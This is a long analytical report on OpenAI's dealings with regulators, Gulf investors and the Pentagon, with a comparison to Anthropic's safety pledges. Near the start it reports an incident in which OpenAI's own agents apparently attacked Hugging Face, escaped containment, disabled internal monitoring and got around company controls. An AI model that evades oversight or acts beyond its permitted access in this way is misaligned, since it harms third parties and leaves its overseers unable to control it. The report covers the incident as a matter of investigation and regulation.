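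The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, they would owe $400,000, about nine minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. Bonta's other demands matter more. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

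OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days of OpenAI. Those disclosures are relevant to whether Bonta is being fair, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI hid most of its incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others under its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It did not say then whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over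 safety incidents*).

### The limits on outside investigators

OpenAI also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Within those dates it gave them generous access, including about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and their unedited reasoning. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. METR said OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent".

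The week chosen for the outside researchers to assess included the attack but not most of the decisions that matter for judging the company. The activity that led to the attack began in May. The researchers' week started on 7 July, when OpenAI's staff resumed testing after seeing several warning signs, so the researchers had no mandate to assess how the company had handled those warnings. It ended before 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

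OpenAI described the missing weeks in its own report and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But the public has only the company's account of whether managers acted responsibly. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Bonta and the FTC can legally demand this kind of material, but invited researchers see only what the company chooses to show them.

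### The calls for stricter rules

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to tighten security so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in favour of independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

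Altman went further at the UN Security Council on 23 September, saying that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that he wanted common international standards and rapid reporting of incidents. He warned against standards that would entrench established companies.

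Some observers see an attempt at regulatory capture. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and create a "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary.

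His argument is weak as long as SB 53 covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, because the new duties would fall on OpenAI and its biggest competitors, not on startups. The duties would protect large companies from smaller competitors only if California lowered that threshold or if smaller companies had to meet the same standard for another reason, such as a customer's demands.

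OpenAI was under pressure. It made its request a month after disclosing the attack and 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit noted that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down.

But OpenAI had begun to change its position before the attack, as its record on state bills shows.

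| Bill | Main effect | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety tests before the release of some large models | Opposed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety policies and incident reports | Supported it only after Newsom had signed it |
| Illinois liability bill (2026) | Protection for AI companies from liability | Supported it, then withdrew its support |
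| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Stronger requirements than SB 53 | Endorsed it by early June |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Safety rules for children's use of companion chatbots | Supported it before it became law |

The company switched its support from the Illinois liability bill to SB 315 after its employees objected to its policy work, so pressure may explain this change too. Its support for SB 1119 is better evidence of a change in practice. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill, this time while he could still veto it.

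Lehane calls the current strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass compatible laws while Congress is deadlocked, and these would eventually become a national standard. Calvin commented that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", but he welcomed OpenAI's admission that a model can be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that less than a year earlier some of those now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws.

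A national standard could still serve OpenAI's interests at the public's expense if it stopped states from passing stricter laws. Lehane wants it to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. The clearest evidence of whether the company was seeking protection for the public or for itself would be whether the standard also limited state laws.

OpenAI also gave a fairly narrow definition of the incidents it wanted SB 53 to cover, limiting them to conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably exclude cases where an agent disabled OpenAI's own monitoring or crashed its servers. Such internal failures were among the warning signs before the attack. The company did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California did not change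 the law.

Pressure explains the timing of OpenAI's requests better than regulatory capture does, though the company's leaders may also have changed their minds after seeing what their models could do. Whatever the motive, the requested measures would burden OpenAI, which says its new safeguards have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would be harder to abandon than a promise. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which assesses AI companies' safety, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

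On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from experts that go well beyond OpenAI's August request. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under such a law, the state would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that a model was under control. OpenAI's position on such a bill will be better evidence of its views on regulation than Altman's speech at the UN.

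## State partnership: foreign money, data centres and the military

Attorneys general and legislators supervise OpenAI, but other parts of government work with it as partners. A state can pay for a frontier lab's work, host its data centres, buy its products or support it politically. Each kind of help gives the state some leverage over the lab.

| Role | What the lab gains | What leverage the state gains |
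|---|---|---|
| Funder | Capital on a scale few private investors can match | It can attach conditions or refuse the next payment |
| Host | Land, electricity and permits for data centres | It controls the site and the power supply, and could seize the machines |
| Customer | Revenue and influence over how officials use AI | It can insist on its own terms and buy from a rival |
| Political patron | Access to leaders and favourable decisions, for instance on exports | It can withdraw its favour or punish the lab |

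The United Arab Emirates now funds and hosts OpenAI's projects and buys the company's products. Such partnerships matter to OpenAI's mission because its founders wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship".

### Early appeals to governments

OpenAI sought government money before it had a commercial arm. Farrow and Marantz report that in summer 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep pace. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings and told one official he would follow up with evidence, but never did. The official investigated, found no sign that the project existed, and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

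The official is anonymous, and Altman's answer is only a partial denial. Altman may have been exaggerating something real, since China published a plan that July to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a public industrial plan is different from a crash programme to build AGI, and officials needed to know which one they were being asked to match.

In the same period, OpenAI's leaders discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested that AI labs form a coalition to avert an arms race and eventually work with an international body. According to several interviews and documents from the time, Brockman proposed instead that OpenAI could raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then policy director, described the goal as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us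 funding". In such a dilemma, each government would pay for fear of what its rivals might get, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody paid.

Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor but dropped it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative said staff had discussed ways to encourage cooperation, such as "an International Space Station for AI", and called any stronger description "utterly ridiculous".

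That denial goes too far, because the plan was more than a stray remark. OpenAI's leaders presented it at a company meeting and took it to a donor, and employees considered resigning over it. Clark now works for Anthropic, but the documents predate that rivalry. But Farrow and Marantz do not report that OpenAI ever proposed the plan to a foreign government. Hedley's most alarming line, "what if we sold it to Putin?", is his own summary of a premise that he says his colleagues did not dispute.

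### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and the chip venture

Altman turned to the Gulf monarchies because few others could pay for what he wanted to build. He met Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, in 2016. According to Hedley's notes, Altman said in September 2018 that he was trying to decide whether OpenAI would ever take "tens of billions" from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

The next month Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, reportedly on the prince's orders. A week later, news broke that Altman had joined the advisory board of Neom, a city the prince planned to build in the desert. Clark recalls telling Altman that he could not stay on the board. Altman left as the prince's role in the killing became clearer, but an anonymous policy consultant told Farrow and Marantz that Altman kept asking whether he could still get Saudi money. The consultant paraphrased his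 question as "can I get away with it?" OpenAI is not known to have taken Saudi money at that time.

In the UAE, Altman's main contact was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, who controls the AI company G42 and $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. In autumn 2023 Altman began recruiting for a venture called ChipCo, apparently without telling OpenAI's board. Gulf states would put up tens of billions of dollars for chip factories and data centres, some of them in the Middle East. By February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal described the plan, he was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Many employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Jan Leike, who led one of them, wrote to urge him not to falsely suggest that the teams had approved the plan.

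Altman was also seeking an American security clearance to join classified discussions of AI policy. A staff member at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that helped coordinate the process, objected that he was raising "hundreds of billions of dollars" from foreign governments and that the UAE had given him a car. Altman withdrew from the process. He would not tell Farrow and Marantz what Tahnoon had given him, but said OpenAI's policy required him to tell the company about gifts from potential business partners. Such disclosure protects OpenAI against a hidden conflict of interest, but does not address the staff member's concern about whether a man seeking so much foreign money should see American secrets.

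The Biden administration required White House approval for exports of sensitive technology and withheld it for Altman's plans. A senior Department of Commerce official told him that there would be no advanced chip-making in the UAE. Officials worried about the Emirates' heavy use of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company with links to China's government, and about reports that American technology had leaked from the UAE to China. These concerns would have applied to any American company that wanted to build there, but some officials also distrusted Altman personally.

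### Stargate and its Abu Dhabi campus

The change of president in January 2025 revived the plan. Just before the inauguration, Altman and Trump spoke for 25 minutes about timing the announcement of a version of the venture so that Trump could take the credit. On 21 January Altman was at the White House for the launch of Stargate, a joint venture to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States. The money was to come from private companies and investors, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The American government provided political support, with Trump hosting the announcement and promising to help the builders get electricity.

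In May 2025 the new administration cancelled Biden's export restrictions, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. G42 is paying for the site, while OpenAI and the software company Oracle will operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. A special agreement lets the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year in return for helping to build equivalent infrastructure in the United States.

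Farrow and Marantz cite a Wall Street Journal report that, four days before the inauguration, Tahnoon paid the Trump family half a billion dollars for a stake in its cryptocurrency company. They present no evidence that OpenAI was involved or that the payment bought the chip agreement. The payment is still a reason to want a fuller account of how the administration weighed the security risks that had worried its predecessor.

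A host government physically controls any data centre on its territory, and no contract can change that. In the worst case, a Gulf monarchy could seize the data centre and train its own powerful models. A former OpenAI executive called the Abu Dhabi project "the most reckless thing that has been done". War is a more immediate danger. Soon after fighting broke out in the Gulf in 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. An executive at a state-owned AI company told the newspaper that work on Stargate UAE never stopped.

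The case for building there is that the UAE has the money and energy to become an AI power anyway, and that the United States is safer if it does so with American chips and operators. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). He also said that the campus could serve about half the world's population and that new rules would keep the technology secure. An ambassador would be expected to say this, but the United States does keep some leverage because the chips arrive in batches and it can stop later ones. It has much less control over chips already in Abu Dhabi. Whether the project is prudent therefore depends largely on safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

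Much less of the campus has been built so far than was announced. The whole site is planned at 5 gigawatts, of which OpenAI's part is 1 gigawatt. The partners aimed to open the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of OpenAI's part and 4% of the whole site, by the end of 2026. Al Otaiba said in May that the first chips had arrived and that this phase would come online "very soon". El Colombiano describes it as almost finished.

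*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reported an estimate one and a half times that of spring 2025. The estimate probably excludes most of the chips, since one gigawatt of AI computing can cost more than $30bn with chips included. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running some of OpenAI's work by September 2025.

The UAE has meanwhile become a larger customer. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's models to plan oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Abu Dhabi investment firms signed further agreements on financial analysis and public administration. Anthropic has also pursued ties with Gulf states. In 2025 Amodei told its staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar,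 and acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators".

### The dispute over a federal backstop

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, far more than its revenue could cover. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make the financing cheaper. Lenders would charge less because taxpayers would repay them if the borrower could not, but the public would bear those losses without necessarily sharing in the profits.

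Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

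Critics soon found a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on 27 October. In it, the company asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers. The letter does not contradict Altman's denial, because a tax credit lowers the cost of building without obliging the public to repay OpenAI's debts. But it shows that OpenAI wanted public money to make its expansion cheaper, as Friar's clumsy description of the financing had suggested.

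### From a ban on military use to the Pentagon

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. In December 2024, it agreed to work with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts covered uses from logistics to "warfighting". Under them, the department could also brief the labs on its missions, and the labs would advise it on AI strategy and forecast the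 risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies should not judge the dangers of their own products.

The full $200 million, spread over two years, was minor for OpenAI, equal to about three days of its revenue in March 2026. The government's main leverage over the labs came from something other than money, as Anthropic discovered.

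Anthropic was the first frontier lab to deploy its models on the military's classified networks. When the Department of War wanted to expand its use of AI on those networks in early 2026, it insisted that suppliers accept "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for foreign adversaries. He said it had also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

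Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Anthropic did not give way, and Hegseth announced that he would blacklist the company. That night Altman announced that the military would use OpenAI's models on its classified networks.

### The two companies' terms compared

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement the next day and amended them on 2 March. Anthropic has published its demands but not its contract, so the table compares Anthropic's demands with the terms OpenAI signed. OpenAI's terms come from *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026).

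| Subject | Anthropic's demand | OpenAI's terms of 27 February | Change on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | None published |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies |
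| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until AI is reliable enough and proper safeguards exist | The AI may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control | None published |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate demand | The AI may not take decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | None published |
| Intelligence agencies | Supports lawful foreign intelligence work | Handling of private information must follow listed laws and orders | Agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
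| Technical safeguards | None described in Amodei's statement | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff involved | None published |

On autonomous weapons, Anthropic wanted a prohibition that went beyond the law, whereas OpenAI's contract repeats limits the department already had. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI's contract could therefore allow a weapon that met the directive, even if Anthropic would have refused to power it.

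OpenAI relies on technical control to close that gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is a sensible barrier to using its models in a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but it does less to prevent a model in a data centre from selecting targets before a weapon is launched.

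The March amendment brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. Amodei's main example was that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's first terms did not clearly prevent this, but the amended terms mention bought data. They are broader than Anthropic's demand in one respect, since they cover domestic surveillance in general and not only mass surveillance. However, they prohibit only what is "intentional" or "deliberate", so they may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching foreigners.

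OpenAI also says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the directive on autonomous weapons by date, but elsewhere refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates. The government could argue that those words mean whatever rules are in force at the time.

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If so, Anthropic lost the contract because it wanted stricter wording, and OpenAI did not negotiate better terms than Anthropic was offered. OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract, but outsiders cannot check this because the usage terms of Anthropic's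 contract are not public.

### Protests and Altman's defence

Before the deadline, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic. Altman wrote to his staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. By then he had been negotiating with the Pentagon for at least two days. Emil Michael, the under-secretary in charge of the talks, had been looking for a replacement for Anthropic. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," Michael told Farrow and Marantz.

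At least two senior OpenAI employees left after the deal, one of them for Anthropic, and many users deleted the ChatGPT app. Altman conceded that the agreement was "definitely rushed". At a staff meeting he told critics they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". Anthropic takes much the same view. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that his company had never objected to a particular operation.

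OpenAI defended the deal mainly by arguing that the armed forces of a democracy need good AI because their adversaries will have it, and that an agreement could calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It said it had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

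The first argument is reasonable, and Anthropic shares it. The second is harder to reconcile with the timing. Anthropic's refusal gave it leverage only while the department lacked a good alternative, and Altman supplied one on the day of the deadline. Google and xAI were also willing to supply one, so OpenAI could not have protected Anthropic by itself. DW reported that the department later signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Michael said it would have been irresponsible to depend on one supplier, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

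Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it applied only to customers' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a direct part of military contracts. That month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked most of the government's measures, describing them as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Lin ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, but by September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

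### How firm OpenAI's limits are

Contract papers released in September 2026 raised doubts about what OpenAI had agreed to earlier in the year. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom decline a military request. OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft and that the final contract omits it.

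The records don't establish whether the signed amendment included the clause. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the amendment on 6 February, but not whether that version included the clause. The department could settle this by releasing the signed text.

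The 27 February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on system oversight. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the difference can't yet be counted in OpenAI's favour.

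OpenAI says its security-cleared staff and safety software let it verify that the military respects the company's limits. Anthropic's experience suggests this may be hard. When asked whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know.

In July 2026 OpenAI set out broader principles for national security work. They do not rule out offensive operations or the use of AI in targeting, though targeting systems require "heightened scrutiny". People must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Commanders can meet the requirement by deciding in advance what kind of target a system may attack, where and for how long. The principles might therefore allow a drone that picks its own targets within those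 limits, which most people would call an autonomous weapon.

OpenAI's new principles are looser than its February promise that its technology would not "direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI says the earlier restrictions still apply to its Pentagon work and are consistent with the new principles. If both stand, the flat prohibition covers the existing agreement and the more flexible standard could govern future ones. OpenAI plans to clarify the principles through its decisions over time, as courts do with case law, but it has committed only to sharing those decisions internally. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law would bind all suppliers, so the government could not avoid it by switching companies.

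The principles also allow for partnerships with Gulf states. OpenAI says that it prefers democratic partners but that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says it will weigh their strategic value against human rights and oversight, but does not say how much each counts.

### Altman and Trump

In 2016 Altman called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America". He gave money to Joe Biden's campaign in 2020, visited the Biden White House at least half a dozen times, and helped develop the 2023 executive order on AI safety tests, which he called a "good start". As Biden's poll numbers fell in 2024, Altman said that America would be fine whoever won. After the election he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him".

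Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. Altman has since called Trump's lighter approach to regulation "a very refreshing change". He told Farrow and Marantz that he and Trump speak a few times a year and that "you can just, like, call him".

OpenAI has gained from the Trump administration's decisions, above all the permission to build in Abu Dhabi that Biden's officials had withheld. But the sequence of events does not prove a senior Biden official's claim that Altman had found a way to make the administration "do his bidding". Chipmakers and Gulf governments also wanted the export rules gone, and Trump had his own reasons to favour large investments. Sacks's rejection of a bailout also shows that the administration does not give OpenAI whatever it wants.

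Outsiders also cannot tell whether Altman changed his opinion of Trump or only how he talks about him. Many other technology executives made the same donation and became friendlier to Trump at the same time, which suggests a shared business interest more than anything particular to Altman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed Trump's election, and when he later publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. Any chief executive who saw this had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Trump, whatever they privately thought of him.

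## Concentrated power: what the accounts say about frontier labs

Critics attribute OpenAI's broken promises to Altman's character, the design of its institutions, and the pressure of capital and competition. Altman's character may explain less of OpenAI's history than they think if any chief executive would have had good reason to stay close to Trump. Many critics combine the three explanations, but each leads to different expectations about how other frontier labs will behave. Anthropic is the best comparison, since former OpenAI employees founded it to avoid what they thought had gone wrong at OpenAI.

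In *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that the frontier labs as a group have come to resemble colonial empires, and that this would be a problem even if honest people ran them.

### Character, design or competition

Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that Altman sets up structures that limit him on paper and then gets rid of them when they would start to matter. If Altman's character is the main cause, there should be similar complaints about him from his other jobs, and labs with other leaders should keep their promises better.

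Toner and the watchdog groups put more emphasis on weak institutions. A board that could not make Altman's dismissal last would have struggled to control an honest chief executive too. If weak institutions are the main cause, the company's promises should last when an outsider can enforce them and fail when the company can release itself from them.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director and a co-founder of Anthropic, has pointed to pressure from investors. "The system of capital markets says, Go faster," he said. Training a frontier model costs more than almost anyone can pay, investors expect a return, and a lab that pauses may lose customers and researchers to one that carries on. If this pressure is the main cause of labs' broken promises, any frontier lab can be expected to drop commitments that start to hurt its business, no matter who runs it.

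### Anthropic's safety pledge

According to Farrow and Marantz, Anthropic's founders believed that the right structure and leadership could protect safety commitments from commercial pressure. Anthropic has a different structure and different leaders from OpenAI but competes in the same market, so its record helps to separate the effects of structure and leadership from those of commercial pressure.

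In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. The company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a level before the protections were ready. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

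Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk but Anthropic cannot. In the first situation, delay would hurt Anthropic least because it would already be ahead.

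The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The analysis also notes that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept.

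### What the comparison does to each explanation

Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge to pause makes it harder to believe that a different chief executive would have kept OpenAI's most demanding promises. Amodei had fought for the Charter's merge-and-assist clause and distrusted Altman, yet his company dropped the pledge and sought investment from Gulf monarchies it called dictatorial. Holden Karnofsky, who had objected to the capped-profit plan as an OpenAI director, led the work on Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic secured $30 billion in new funding the same month.

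OpenAI's early history supports the same conclusion. Its founders were already discussing a for-profit company in 2017, before Altman became chief executive. Another leader would very probably also have taken investors' money and then published less to protect the investment.

Sutskever told Farrow and Marantz that people who end up in positions like Altman's are often interested in power. If so, replacing Altman might not help much, because his successor might well resemble him.

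Altman's character explains more about how OpenAI broke its promises. Anthropic announced its change, published the new text and gave reasons that outsiders could criticise, while OpenAI never announced that it would not honour its superalignment pledge. A more candid leader might have broken the same promise openly or never made it. The complaints from Altman's first company, Loopt, also fit this explanation, because they predate the AI race. Anthropic was not perfectly candid either. Williams and Freund write that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct people who took it that way.

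The comparison also weakens the hope that better internal institutions would be enough. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic could therefore release itself from its pledge without any outsider's permission. It issued four versions of the policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

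OpenAI could not easily free itself from nonprofit control because two attorneys general could have taken it to court. This is good evidence that outside enforcement matters, and it supports Toner's preference for disclosure laws and independent auditors over stronger boards.

Competition is the most likely reason that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Dependence on outside investors cannot be the whole reason, because Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

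But competition does not decide everything. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its pledge. *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the company's annual revenue had passed $20 billion by March. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of that, but the threatened blacklisting could have cost Anthropic far more. OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same market and accepted the government's terms. Anthropic may have gained some customers and staff by refusing, but it could not have counted on that.

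Later events also contradict the claim that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Neither had an agreement that bound its competitors. The open-ended pause in Anthropic's old pledge would have required giving up much more, but these delays show that leaders have some freedom to put safety first.

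Clark's explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because it blames the market rather than the company. Williams and Freund argued that if competition really was the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so by proposing a law in November 2026.

### Hao's case that the labs are empires

Hao argues that frontier labs claim resources that are not theirs, rely on poorly paid labour, control the production of knowledge, and justify all this with a mission to improve the world. She compares them to European empires, which took land and labour and claimed to be civilising the people they ruled.

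Her first example of a claimed resource is data. According to Deck, she reports that OpenAI collected as much of the internet as it could and left copyright disputes for later. She also reported from Chile and Uruguay, where residents opposed new data centres during severe droughts. In Uruguay, the researcher Daniel Pena sued the environment ministry, which was keeping secret how much water a planned Google data centre would need. He won in March 2023, and the ministry revealed that Google planned to use two million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use.

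Those were Google's projects, but Hao also reports that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used about 11.5 million gallons of water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. That was 6% of the local district's water, and the state was in its second year of drought.

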